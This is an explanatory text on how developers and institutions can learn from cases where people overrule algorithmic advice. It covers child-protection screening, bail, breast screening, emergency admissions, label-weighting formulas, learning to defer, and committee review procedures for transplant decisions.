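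### Outcomes that nobody sees

Breast screening is unusual because a cancer tends to become apparent whatever the panel decides. In many other settings, the decision determines whether anyone observes the outcome. A bank, for instance, learns whether an applicant repays a loan only if it grants the loan. This problem, known as selective labels, also affected the Oregon admissions study.

Suppose a model recommends that a child-protection agency investigate 100 calls, and staff follow it in 66. Investigators find a family in need of help in 30 of those. Nobody investigates the other 34, so the model was right in at least 30 of the 100 calls and at most 64. Developers who look only at the investigated calls will put its accuracy at 30 out of 66, or 45%. That figure is correct for all 100 calls only if the 34 that staff dismissed were as serious as the rest. Staff presumably dismissed them because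 they seemed less serious, and if staff were right, 45% is too high.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) uses a technical fault at a real hotline to study overrulings in another way. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses a model to score calls about possible child abuse or neglect from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child will be removed from home is high enough, the screen labels the call "mandatory", and staff need a supervisor's approval to dismiss it. For some time, the software wrongly read certain facts about families as zero, so some calls received the wrong score. De-Arteaga and colleagues later calculated the correct scores.

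Staff followed the mandatory label in 66% of the calls that had it, but in only 57% of those where the fault had produced it. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, staff sent almost 60% of calls to investigators if the correct score was higher and about 30% otherwise. They could still listen to the caller and open the original records, which did not contain the fault. They had also learned the job before the model existed, so newer staff might not do as well.

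These figures show that staff noticed when the software displayed the wrong score, but not that the correct score was right about the child. To check that, De-Arteaga and colleagues looked at whether the agency offered the family services after investigating. Among investigated calls with displayed scores of 11 to 15, the agency offered services in more than half of those where the displayed score was too low and in 15% of the others. This suggests that staff were right to send those calls for investigation. It can't show whether they were right to dismiss a call, because this outcome doesn't exist for a family that nobody visits. The decision to offer services is also another official's judgment, and that official may overlook the same things as the person who screened the call.

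Bail decisions lose evidence in the same one-sided way. A court learns whether a defendant will return for trial only if a judge releases that defendant. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Albright of Kentucky judges, who received risk scores but could override them. The racial gap in detention grew after judges began receiving the scores, partly because they overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. If the model was right that such a defendant was low-risk, the override kept the court from confirming it, because a person in jail can't miss a court date. Developers who retrain the model on released defendants won't see those mistakes.

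Comparing judges can recover some of the missing outcomes. Suppose a court assigns cases at random to a strict judge and a lenient one, and a model recommends detaining 100 defendants in each group. The strict judge releases 20 of them, and 4 miss their trial. The lenient judge releases 40, and 12 miss it. If the lenient judge releases everyone the strict judge would, the extra 20 releases account for 8 missed trials. The strict judge's overrulings go wrong 20% of the time, and the lenient judge's extra ones 40%. The comparison gives no estimate for the 60 defendants whom both judges would detain.

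A hospital with only one committee can't compare it with another, but it can order further tests for a random sample of the patients whose cases the committee dismissed, as long as the tests do little harm. GEMINI did part of this by giving each dismissed flag another review, although the reviewers ordered further tests for only 55 of the 1,345 women. This kind of sampling isn't possible when the committee is deciding who gets a single kidney.

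### A test for knowledge the model lacks

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a test for whether people know something that the model doesn't. Counting who was right more often doesn't reveal this, even when outcomes are available.

The study included 3,617 patients who came to three emergency departments with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. Doctors had to decide whether to admit each patient. For this decision, hospitals often use the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which adds up points for nine facts such as pulse, blood pressure and hemoglobin. The study defined admission as the right decision if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to come back within 30 days. Because the last condition covers patients whom the doctors discharged, the study largely avoids selective labels.

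The test has four steps:

1. Find pairs of patients who are identical on all nine facts.
2. Count the doctors' errors in these pairs.
3. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the two patients' admission decisions, then count the errors again.
4. Repeat the third step many times, and see how often the swapped decisions do as well as the real ones.

If the doctors had only the nine facts, chance would decide which of two patients with the same facts they admitted, and swapping the two decisions would do no harm on average. But if a doctor admits one patient and discharges the other, and only the first turns out to need treatment, swapping the decisions creates two errors. If this happens much more often than the reverse, the doctors must have used something outside the nine facts.

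Alur and colleagues found that, among 1,000 identical pairs, a swap added errors in 42 and removed them in two. It made no difference in the other 956, because the doctors had made the same decision for both patients or both had the same outcome. If the doctors had known nothing extra, the 44 pairs in which the swap mattered would have split about evenly, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 42 to 2 would be less than one in a billion. The doctors may have known, for example, which patients were taking blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely but aren't part of the score.

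This result shows that neither the score nor any more sophisticated model can replace what the doctors knew if it has only the nine facts. The remedy is to record more facts or to keep listening to the doctors.

A committee could use the test too, but it decides far fewer cases and will rarely see two that are identical. Alur and colleagues note that one can instead pair cases by the model's prediction, which tests whether people add anything to that particular model. The invented committee could form up to 500 such pairs from five years of cases. In the hospital data, 250 pairs were enough for a clear result, with a split of 12 to 1, but 100 pairs gave only 5 to 1, which could still be chance. The committee would also need to know the right answer in each case. For a dispute over moral priorities, that answer would have to come from a careful independent review.

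The test also doesn't identify which overrulings were correct, and it assumes that the decisions don't change the outcome. For example, if a night in the hospital saves a patient's life, the admission will look unnecessary.

In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) use a similar idea to find the cases where human judgment helps. They group cases that algorithms can't tell apart and check whether experts can. In an X-ray classification task, human judgment could improve the predictions for nearly 30% of patients, and the method could identify this group in advance. A hospital could then give an overruling more weight in those cases.

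### When one mistake is worse than another

A simple count of errors can also be misleading, as the emergency doctors' results show. About 42% of the patients needed admission, so the percentages that Alur and colleagues report give the following numbers per 1,000 patients.

| Per 1,000 patients | Doctors | Admit if score is above 2 | Admit if score is above 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary admissions | 441 | 331 | 93 |
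| Patients wrongly sent home | 4 | 13 | 113 |
| Correct decisions | 55% | 66% | 79% |

A rule that admits patients with a score above 7 makes fewer than half as many errors as the doctors do. It makes 348 fewer unnecessary admissions but sends home 109 more patients who needed care. The doctors' decisions are therefore better overall if wrongly sending a patient home is more than about three times as bad as an unnecessary admission, and most people would probably say that it is. With a cutoff of 2, the doctors' decisions are better only if wrongly sending a patient home is more than roughly 12 times as bad, and rounding in the published percentages makes that figure uncertain.

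The pair test doesn't depend on this ratio, because a swap that adds errors always adds one of each kind. Any tally of who was right in a set of overrulings does depend on it. In the London study, the panels were right in 96% of the cases where they overruled the program. They spared 2,307 women an unnecessary recall but dismissed 93 cancers, so they avoided about 25 false alarms for each cancer missed. If missing a cancer is as bad as 50 false alarms, recalling all 2,400 women would have been better than recalling none.

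At a ratio of 30, whether overruling the program was the better policy depends on what a recall would have achieved. Further tests might not have found the cancers that the program had marked in the wrong place. If only the women with a correct mark would have benefited, and the nine cancers without a known location were correctly marked as often as the others, the panels lost about 53 cancers instead of 93. They would then have avoided about 43 false alarms for each cancer lost, which makes overruling the better policy.

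The drawbacks are greater when radiologists overrule the program in the other direction, by recalling women whose mammograms it tagged as normal. In the German study, consensus discussions of these mammograms led to 1,885 recalls of women without cancer and found 20 cancers, or about 94 false alarms per cancer. The German and London figures come from different programs and different women. But if both patterns held at one center, it could find more cancers with the same number of recalls by accepting some of the flags it now dismisses and investigating fewer of the mammograms tagged as normal.

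Missed cancers also differ in seriousness, so giving them all the same penalty would be crude. Among the Norwegian women whose mammograms had been dismissed, interval cancers had a median diameter of 20 mm and had spread to the lymph nodes in 42% of cases with data, compared with 14 mm and about 20% for cancers found at the next screening. In London, 52 of the 93 cancers were found at the next screening and 28 were interval cancers.

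The screening program has to decide how many unnecessary recalls it would accept to find one more cancer, because developers can't work this out from the outcome data. Ideally, it would decide before anyone sees how the overrulings turned out. Until it does, developers should keep separate counts of the flags the panel dismissed and the normal results it questioned.

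## Updating the model

Once reviews or outcomes have shown which overrulings were probably right, developers have to decide how much of the model to change. Changing too little leaves known errors in place, while changing too much can let a handful of unusual cases undo a rule that works well elsewhere. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2021) call the second risk over-updating in *Bayesian logistic regression for online recalibration and revision of risk prediction models*.

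### Six responses, from smallest to largest

| Response | What changes | Overrulings that justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Log and wait | Nothing | About as many as the model's probabilities predict, with no common reason |
| Recalibrate | The model's confidence | Too many at a given level of confidence, in all types of case |
| Refit on new labels | The weights on facts the model already has | Many that lean the same way and that reviewers uphold |
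| Add a missing variable | The facts the model receives | Several that cite the same outside fact |
| Stop advising on a class of cases | Where the model gives advice | Mostly correct ones, in a class where developers can't supply what the model lacks |
| Rebuild | The target, the data or the type of model | Correct ones in most classes, or a change in the standard itself |

After most single overrulings, developers can record the case and wait. When the invented model is 85% likely to be right, the committee should overrule it in 22% of cases even if the model needs no repair. Waiting is reasonable if the actual rate is close to that and the reasons for overruling have nothing in common. *Predictive case control designs for modification learning* (2020) notes that unnecessary recalibration may introduce variation of its own, and suggests first testing whether the model is already well enough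 calibrated.

One simple form of recalibration multiplies the log-odds of every prediction by the same number:

New log-odds = b × old log-odds

With b = 0.7, a prediction of 95% becomes 89%, 80% becomes 73%, and 60% becomes 57%. In a choice between two patients, the model still recommends the same one, so this step only lowers the model's confidence in its 150 errors and can't remove any of them. The lower confidence helps developers judge later overrulings. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, a review, recommends recalibration when a model ranks cases well but gives probabilities that are too high or too low, and more extensive changes when the ranking is poor. Developers can use a committee's log to check the ranking roughly. If the ranking is good, correct overrulings should be more common among the model's less confident recommendations.

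Refitting estimates the model's weights again from new labels. Developers need it when, for example, the committee keeps choosing the patient who has waited longer and reviewers agree with the committee. It takes more data than recalibration because it estimates more numbers. In *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, strategies that always refitted the model never did better than recalibration, and often needed substantially more data to do nearly as well. But that study was about clinical prediction, where a more accurate probability is useful in itself. Recalibration helps a committee much less if it only lowers the model's confidence in a wrong recommendation.

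*Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* describes closed testing, a procedure that helps developers avoid changing a model more than the new data justify. They first check whether a fully refitted model fits the new data significantly better than the original. If not, they keep the original. Otherwise, they try recalibrating it, and they use the refitted model only if it fits significantly better than the recalibrated one.

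Adjusting the model's weights won't help if it lacks the deciding fact, such as whether a parent is raising children alone. When developers add a fact like this, they also have to record it in cases where the committee accepted the advice, or they won't know how often the fact made no difference.

Some facts can't be recorded in time, such as a wish that the patient expresses only in clinic. If the committee is usually right to overrule the model in cases that depend on such facts, the model should give no advice in those cases. Developers can also withhold advice while they prepare a better fix. Withholding it gives them committee decisions that the model hasn't influenced.

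Rebuilding makes sense when the standard has changed, as it did for oesophageal cancer after the ESOPEC trial. Otherwise, it discards what developers learned in building the old model and, according to *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment*, can confuse people who are used to that model. Large updates can be rare. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* describes how Davis and colleagues used monitoring to decide when to update a model of kidney injury after a heart procedure. Over six years, they retrained it once and recalibrated it twice. This left it better calibrated than the original model, which came to overestimate the risk.

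Some overrulings call for no change to the model. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 35 out of 50 primary-care clinicians who reject a recommended heart drug because they aren't confident about starting it. If the model learns from these rejections that the drug is a poor choice, it will stop recommending it, although the advice was right and the clinicians needed support. The paper calls this suppression bias. A transplant committee could cause it by turning down organs that its surgeons have little experience with.

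To address this, the researchers propose estimating each clinician's skill along with the value of each treatment, and giving more weight to the choices of skilled clinicians. They also point out that an acceptance from someone who accepts 95% of all recommendations is nearly uninformative. The researchers work at a company, Altitude, and have not yet published a test of their framework.

### Why one overruling rarely changes a rule

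Suppose developers think there is a 5% chance that the model's rule for single parents is wrong. A committee that is right 90% of the time would overrule the model in 90% of single-parent cases if the rule is wrong, and in 10% if it is right. One overruling raises the chance that the rule is wrong from 5% to 32%, so the rule is still probably right. A second overruling in the next such case raises that chance to 81%.

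The second overruling adds that much only if the committee's errors are random. If the committee favors these parents for reasons it would reject on reflection, ten overrulings may all come from the same habit. Reviewers should therefore look at a few of them before developers change the rule.

A single case also has too many possible explanations. Patient B was the only adult at home, but may also have been the younger patient or lived nearer the hospital, and a developer could take any of these to be the reason.

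One overruling is enough to justify updating the model when it exposes a fault that someone can verify directly. After a user pointed out that a patient was already taking carvedilol, the hospital could confirm the fault from its list of drugs without waiting for more complaints.

### Labels for the 220 overrulings

To refit the model, developers need a label for every case. In the invented example, the committee accepted the advice in 780 cases, and 15 of those have wrong labels that developers can't identify from the log. Choosing labels for the 220 overruled cases is harder. The table below uses the version of the model that is right 73% of the time in half the cases and 97% of the time in the other half.

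| Label for each overruling | Wrong labels | Extra panel time |
|---|---|---|
| The committee's decision | 85 | None |
| The model's recommendation | 135 | None |
| Whichever was likelier to be right | 50 | None |
| Both, weighted by how likely each was to be right | Equivalent to 77 | None |
| The verdict of a panel that is right 99% of the time | About 2 | 110 hours |

Ignoring the overrulings is the worst of these options, because the model keeps its own answer in every case. Dropping the overruled cases from the training data has much the same effect, because the model already gives the committee's answer in the remaining 780.

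Developers can do better with the formula for the chance that the committee was right. That chance is 77% in the 158 overrulings where the model was less confident and 22% in the other 62. If developers use the committee's answer as the label in the first group and the model's in the second, they get about 50 wrong.

They can also keep both answers and weight them. With w as the chance that the committee was right, and "loss" as the penalty that training tries to reduce:

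Loss = w × loss(committee's answer) + (1 − w) × loss(model's recommendation)

These labels put more total weight on wrong answers, the equivalent of 77 cases instead of 50, but they don't teach the model false certainty. The committee's answer is wrong in nearly a quarter of the 158 less confident cases, and all-or-nothing labels would present each of those answers as certain.

The weights on the labels depend on the model's estimated probability of being right. The model learns only if the committee overrules it at a different rate than that probability predicts. Otherwise, the weighted labels average out to the same probability. Suppose the model is estimated to be right in 85% of cases of some type, and the committee overrules it in 40% of them instead of the predicted 22%. The weighted labels then lower the estimate to 74%. If developers keep recalculating the weights with each new estimate,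 it settles at about 63%, so stopping after one round corrects only about half of the error.

A panel that spends half an hour on each case gives much cleaner labels, but the 220 reviews take 110 hours, or 22 hours a year. If that is too much, the panel could review only the overrulings where w is closest to 50%, especially in common types of case.

### When wrong labels do little harm

Random label errors often leave the best recommendation unchanged. Suppose patient A is the right choice in 80% of some type of case, and the committee errs in 10% of cases, whichever patient is right. The committee will choose A in 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 74% of them. As long as the error rate is below one half, the committee will choose A in most cases whenever A is right in most of them. With enough data, the model will still recommend A, but with too little confidence.

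Training the model on the committee's decisions works only if developers include accepted recommendations as well as overrulings. Suppose the model correctly recommends option A in 50 cases of some type, and the committee mistakenly chooses B in five of them. If developers train the model on all 50 cases, it will go on recommending A, because the committee chose A 90% of the time. It will switch to B if they train it on the five overrulings alone.

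When developers know the error rate, e, they can correct the loss for it:

Corrected loss = [(1 − e) × loss(recorded label) − e × loss(other label)] / (1 − 2e)

Over many cases, the errors cancel, and the average equals the loss developers would have calculated from the correct labels. The same correction turns the observed 74% back into (0.74 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 80%. It gives (0.60 − 0.10) / 0.80, or about 63%, for the type of case where the committee accepted only 60% of the recommendations, which matches the result of repeated weighting.

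The correction becomes unstable as the error rate rises. At a 10% error rate, it multiplies the loss for the recorded label by 1.125 and subtracts 0.125 times the loss for the other label. At 40%, the multipliers are 3 and 2, so a few labels that happen to be wrong can change the model substantially.

Random errors can still change the best recommendation if they are more common in one direction. For example, an admissions board might accept 95% of the applicants it should accept but reject only 80% of those it should reject. If more than 40% but fewer than 50% of applicants of a given type deserve a place, the board will admit most of them. A model trained on its decisions will recommend them too, although advising against them would be right more often. Developers need both error rates to correct this.

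The model copies systematic errors whenever they affect most cases of some type. For example, the committee chooses the wrong patient in 80% of the 125 cases that depend on waiting time. If developers apply the correction with the committee's average error rate of 10%, the result is worse, because the correction raises that 80% to 87.5%. If they use the true error rate for these cases, 80%, the formula correctly gives zero. Developers can get the true rate only by reviewing this type of case separately.

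### Learning from experts where they are consistent

De-Arteaga and colleagues combined two imperfect kinds of label in a study of the child abuse hotline in Allegheny County. Their training data came from 46,544 calls between 2010 and 2014, before the county had a risk model. The recorded outcome was whether the authorities removed the child from home within two years. This outcome misses children who were at risk but whose families needed only support.

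The method uses the workers' decisions as labels only where a model can predict them with at least 95% confidence and the prediction doesn't depend on just a few workers. For all other cases, it uses the recorded outcomes. The researchers tested for this dependence by calculating how much a prediction would change if each worker's past decisions counted slightly more.

De-Arteaga and colleagues first tested this on real emergency patients' vital signs with 20 simulated triage experts. The recorded outcome was hospitalization, but some patients in the simulation needed priority without being ill enough for a hospital stay. A model trained on hospitalization had an area under the curve of 0.796, one trained on the experts' decisions had 0.544, and one trained on the combined labels had 0.858. When the experts wrongly turned away 72% of the patients in one group, the combined labels still gave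 0.860, because the method does not use expert decisions that are this inconsistent.

They then made the experts biased against women. When every expert turned away 80% of the women who needed priority, the combined labels still did slightly better than outcomes alone, at 0.807 against 0.795. When every expert turned away all women, the figure fell to 0.602. The method therefore filters out partial biases but copies a complete one. The combined labels also lowered the share of women the model selected, relative to men, and the drop was much larger in the second case. Such a drop is a useful warning sign of bias, though not proof of it.

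On the hotline data, the model trained on combined labels was better than the outcome model at finding families who later received services or whose reports investigators confirmed, and about as good at predicting removals. The researchers could make these comparisons only for calls that workers had investigated.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) describes an earlier version of the method, designed for cases where nobody ever sees an outcome. For defendants whom no judge would release, for example, the method uses the judges' decision as the label. It helped on partly simulated data but made no difference to overall accuracy on the hotline's real data, probably because there were few types of call that workers almost always dismissed.

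A small committee may gain little from this approach. If the invented committee makes random errors in 10% of every type of case, it is never more than 90% consistent, and the 95% threshold excludes all its decisions. Developers could lower the threshold, but at 80% they would accept the committee's mistakes about waiting time.

### Advising where people make mistakes

*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) argues that developers should aim for the best final decisions, which depend on how people respond to the advice. Learning from an overruling usually means making the model more accurate, but a less accurate model can be more helpful if people make better decisions with its advice.

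In a test of this idea, 1,083 online participants each decided whether to hire 25 hypothetical applicants. Participants knew the role each applicant wanted, while the algorithm had only the applicant's personality type, from A to E. Either fact alone was enough to make the right decision 76% of the time. All the engineering applicants were good, so participants needed no help with them.

A predictive algorithm used the most accurate rule based on personality alone, which was to recommend hiring everyone except type A. A complementary algorithm used the best rule for applicants who weren't engineers. It also advised against type E, since most of the good applicants of that type were engineers, but otherwise gave the same advice. Participants would have been right 72% of the time if they had always followed the complementary algorithm.

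| | Correct decisions | Decisions against the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | 69.5% | – |
| Predictive algorithm | 76.2% | 19.7% |
| Complementary algorithm | 81.6% | 25.6% |

Participants overruled the better adviser more often. A manager who judged the two algorithms by their overruling rates would have picked the wrong one.

McLaughlin and Spiess knew exactly what the participants in their experiment knew, but developers usually don't know this about their users. The two researchers therefore also derived a rule called learning from mistakes, which requires only people's unaided decisions and the right answers. For each type of case, developers look at the people who would decide against a possible recommendation. When both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the algorithm makes the recommendation if at least half of those decisions would be mistakes. Otherwise it gives no advice.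 McLaughlin and Spiess prove that this rule has the best worst-case result if people follow advice at least as readily when they would otherwise be wrong as when they would otherwise be right, and if they decide at least as well without a recommendation as they did before the algorithm existed.

In the invented example, the model and the committee's unaided decision differ in 220 cases. Following the advice in all of them would correct 85 of the committee's errors and create 135 new ones. The model should therefore give no advice if the committee is as likely to follow bad advice as good. It becomes useful if the committee is at least 135/85, or about 1.6, times as likely to follow good advice as bad. When the model is 97% likely to be right, following it does more good than harm even if the committee can't tell good advice from bad.

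Data on unaided decisions can't show how people will respond to advice. When McLaughlin and Spiess applied the rule to the participants who had no algorithm, it produced the predictive algorithm under one assumption about how they would respond to advice and the complementary algorithm under another. Only an experiment could show which algorithm was better. A committee could run a small experiment by randomly withholding the advice in some cases.

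### Leaving cases to the committee

Learning to defer is a way to train a system to hand some cases over to people. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, explain the basic rule: the system leaves a case to the expert if the expert's chance of being right is at least as high as the model's. Developers add "defer" to the model's list of possible answers. During training, the model earns credit for the right answer, and for "defer" when the expert was right:

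Loss = −log(probability of the right answer) − [if the expert was right] log(probability of "defer")

With the invented committee, the system would defer whenever the model's chance of being right is 90% or less. In the version where the model is right 97% of the time in half the cases, the system would decide those 500 and leave the other 500 to the committee. Together they would make 15 + 50 = 65 errors, instead of the 100 the committee would make alone. An advisory model can't decide cases, but it can use the same rule to choose when to give advice.

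The rule needs a current estimate of the expert's accuracy, which can change within a day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues' system learns how an expert's accuracy usually changes over a session and tracks whether recent answers were right.

In one test, the system could pass everyday photographs to simulated people whose accuracy followed the records of three real annotators. It was 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points more accurate than a system that ignored time. When the researchers replayed the annotators' actual answers, the gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, although the smallest could be due to chance. Most of the gain came from the usual pattern of accuracy over time, since withholding all feedback on recent answers reduced it by at most 0.36 points. A test on chest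 X-rays may overstate the gains a hospital would get, because the researchers amplified the simulated radiologists' fatigue to make the methods easier to tell apart.

A system that rarely defers can't detect when the expert has become reliable again, because it receives the expert's answers only in the cases it defers. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring occasionally just to gather feedback. They also say experts should remain able to override the system, since it takes on more cases when it rates the expert as unreliable, and it may be wrong. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) adds that accountability can become unclear when a model and a person share a decision.

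### Keeping a confident answer against a weak label

If a model is often more accurate than the committee that labels its cases, it might do well to resist some of the labels. Researchers who train language models face the same problem. In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced weak-to-strong generalization, in which a strong model learns from the labels of a weaker one. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives their measure of success:

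Share of the gap recovered = (strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) / (strong model trained on true labels − weak model)

If the weak model scores 60%, the strong model scores 70% with weak labels, and it would score 80% with true ones, it has recovered half of the gap. Burns and colleagues found that strong models often outperform their weak teachers, though usually not by the full gap. They improved the results in some tasks by adding a term that rewards the strong model for keeping its own confident answers:

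Loss = (1 − α) × loss(weak label) + α × loss(model's own confident answer)

Suppose the model gives patient A 97%, the committee chooses patient B, and α is 0.5. Training then treats the case as an even split instead of a clear vote for B. The weighted label would give B only 22%, because it accounts for how reliable the model and the committee are. The confidence term ignores reliability, so it preserves the model's confident errors as strongly as its correct answers, which would be a serious flaw if the model were overconfident.

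Researchers have since tried to identify which weak labels to trust. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to estimate, from a weak model's internal activity, whether its answer was right. They then trained the strong model only on the answers the network scored highest. In one test on general-knowledge questions, the weak model was right 43.1% of the time.

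| Training of the strong model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 73.8% |
| Randomly chosen weak labels | 74.7% |
| Labels on which two weak models agreed | 76.7% |
| Labels with the highest trust scores | 80.9% |
| True labels | 81.2% |

In five of eight such pairs of models, training on the trusted labels was statistically as good as training on true labels, and in one it was better. The trust network needs examples with known answers, and it became less reliable when Uzunoğlu and colleagues moved it from one kind of task to another, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess.

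Nobody can read a committee's internal activity, but the log records some substitutes, namely the time the committee took, the margin of its private vote, and whether anyone opened the relevant report. Developers could use reviewed cases to estimate how the committee's accuracy depends on these. With 44 overrulings a year, they could estimate only a very simple form of this relationship.

### Testing an update on held-back cases

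Before changing anything, developers should set aside some reviewed cases and never train on them. They can then run the old and new models on these cases and count only those where the two give different answers. If the new model corrects 14 errors among 200 held-back cases and introduces six, its measured accuracy rises by four percentage points. But if the two models were equally good, chance alone would produce a result at least this favorable about 6% of the time. With 18 corrections and six new errors, the probability falls to about 1%.

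The test set has to include accepted recommendations, in the same proportion as in practice. Suppose it has 100 overrulings and 100 accepted recommendations, and an update corrects 20 errors in the first group but adds eight in the second. The model then gets 12 more test cases right. But only 22% of cases in practice are overrulings, so overall accuracy changes by 0.22 × 20 − 0.78 × 8, a loss of about 1.8 percentage points.

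Developers can also make a test set unreliable by reusing it. If they test 15 useless updates, each with an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 54%. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) presents an approval procedure for this problem. The researchers applied it to a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in intensive care, reusing the same 500 admissions to judge 15 successive changes. A committee with only a few dozen reviewed cases a year should test few updates and keep adding new cases to the test set.

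### The decision in the case itself

A low training weight affects only the model's future recommendations. Even if the formula gives a 22% chance that the committee was right to choose patient B, patient B still gets the kidney. The committee may know something decisive about this case, as in the broken-leg example. Its freedom to reject the advice would also mean little if a rejection took effect only when the model's probabilities supported it.

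The software should therefore store training weights separately from the case file, where they can't delay a decision or mark it as provisional. If members thought an unusual vote might not count, some would follow the advice, and the developers would lose the independent judgments they need. Mou and colleagues see a related danger in records of experts' accuracy, which employers could use to monitor individual workers. Anyone who believes the committee made a mistake about patient B should tell the committee before the operation, whatever weight the case later receives in training.

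## Asking the committee to look again

When the committee chose patient B for the kidney, nobody had opened the antibody report. If it shows that B's immune system will probably reject the organ, the committee can still change its decision until the operation begins. Retraining the model won't help either patient, so someone has to take the case back to the committee. The hospital should decide in advance when that is worth doing.

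### Whether disagreement creates a duty

Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, propose a "rule of disagreement". A doctor makes a diagnosis, and an AI system then makes its own. The doctor may go ahead if the two diagnoses match, but must ask another doctor if they conflict.

Kempt and Nagel start from how doctors settle disagreements. Two doctors who reach different diagnoses from the same evidence can ask for each other's reasons, and one may persuade the other. The doctor in charge can't dismiss a colleague's opinion without a justification. The same is true of an AI system's opinion, but the doctor can't argue with the system. Kempt and Nagel compare the system to a colleague with an excellent record who disagrees but dies before explaining why. The doctor shouldn't simply adopt the dead colleague's diagnosis, because that colleague can no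 longer take responsibility for it. Another living doctor can discuss the case and share the responsibility.

Language models can now answer questions about their advice, which weakens part of this argument. But the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its recommendation, and it still can't take responsibility for a mistake.

Kempt and Nagel briefly extend the rule to a "diagnostic council" of several doctors. But a seven-member committee has already exchanged reasons and shares responsibility, so it serves most of the rule's purpose without an eighth person. It may still lack an independent opinion, since its members read the same summary and heard the same discussion. The extra doctor should therefore be someone who wasn't at the meeting.

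That doctor shouldn't automatically have the deciding vote. In the invented example, the committee is right in 61% of its 220 overrulings. An outsider who settled all of them would have to be right more often than that to reduce mistakes, and disputed cases are probably harder than average.

Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, reply that agreement needs justifying too. A doctor and an AI system can reach the same conclusion for different reasons, or by coincidence, and both can be wrong. They argue that if disagreement requires consulting another doctor, agreement does too. But then using the AI system would slow diagnosis, which may be a reason to reject the rule.

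How reassuring agreement should be depends on whether the model and the committee make the same mistakes. If their errors are independent, the committee is right in 765 of the 780 cases where it agrees with the model, or 98%, compared with 90% of all cases. It then makes sense to spend more time on overrulings than on agreements. But if all 100 of the committee's errors are also the model's, the two agree in 950 cases and the committee is right in 850 of them, or 89%, so agreement is no reassurance. Jongsma and Sand's objection is therefore strongest when the model learned from the committee's own decisions. Hospitals can review some agreements, even though few could review them all.

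In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) reject the idea that one side has to win. They imagine a 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. An AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the doctor prefers to monitor the patient without drugs. Asking another doctor could delay treatment, and that doctor might suggest a third option.

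Pozzi and colleagues would first ask what the disagreement is about. The doctor may have evidence that the system lacks, such as how ill the patient looks. Their recommendations may also differ because they weigh the same evidence differently, or because one is meant to prevent a clot and the other a hemorrhage. The doctor might then choose a short course of blood thinners, which neither had suggested at first. Pozzi and colleagues conclude that no standard protocol should cover every disagreement.

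A cancer team can often take a middle course, such as repeating a scan. A transplant committee must give a kidney to one patient, but it can wait while someone reads a report. It also needs to know what the disagreement is about, because reading the report may settle a dispute about evidence but not one about how much priority parents should get.

The objection to a standard protocol is convincing about how a disagreement should end, but less convincing about which cases should return to the committee. Without a fixed rule for choosing those cases, whoever runs the model could reopen only the decisions they dislike.

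### Which overrulings to return

A case should go back for review if the committee was probably wrong, the mistake would be serious, and there is still time to correct it. The next table uses the version of the model that is 97% likely to be right in half the cases and 73% likely in the other half. It assumes that an independent panel reviews each overruling, is right 90% of the time, and makes the final decision.

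| Over five years | Model 97% likely to be right | Model 73% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|
| Overrulings | 62 | 158 |
| Committee's mistakes among them | 48 | 37 |
| Mistakes the panel corrects | 44 | 33 |
| New mistakes the panel makes | 1 | 12 |
| Net improvement per ten reviews | 6.8 | 1.3 |

Reviewing only the first group takes about 12 reviews a year and achieves two-thirds of the total improvement. The alerts in the German breast screening study and the "safety net" in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* use a similar threshold.

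These benefits depend on the model being well calibrated. If the model is right in only 70% of the cases it calls 97% likely, the committee will overrule it 170 times in that group, and ten reviews will correct a net of only about one mistake.

An unread document that could change the decision should trigger a review, however confident the model is. In the kidney case, the model was about 89% likely to be right, too low for a 97% threshold. But the stakes were high and nobody had opened the antibody report, which was reason enough to ask the committee to look again.

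Committees differ in how much time they have to reconsider. An admissions board can reconsider until it sends its letters, and a cancer team until treatment starts. Either could wait a day before announcing a disputed decision. A transplant committee may have only an hour, so it needs a reviewer on call.

### How the second look works

One workable procedure has five steps:

1. A staff member who wasn't at the meeting checks the facts given to the model and the committee against the full file.
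2. Two outside reviewers read the file and record their own choices, without knowing the vote or the model's recommendation.
3. The reviewers read a short argument for each option, in random order and in the same format. They may change their choices, but the record keeps both versions.
4. The committee receives any corrected facts and the reviewers' reasons, then votes again, privately at first.
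5. The secretary records the result next to the original decision without replacing it.

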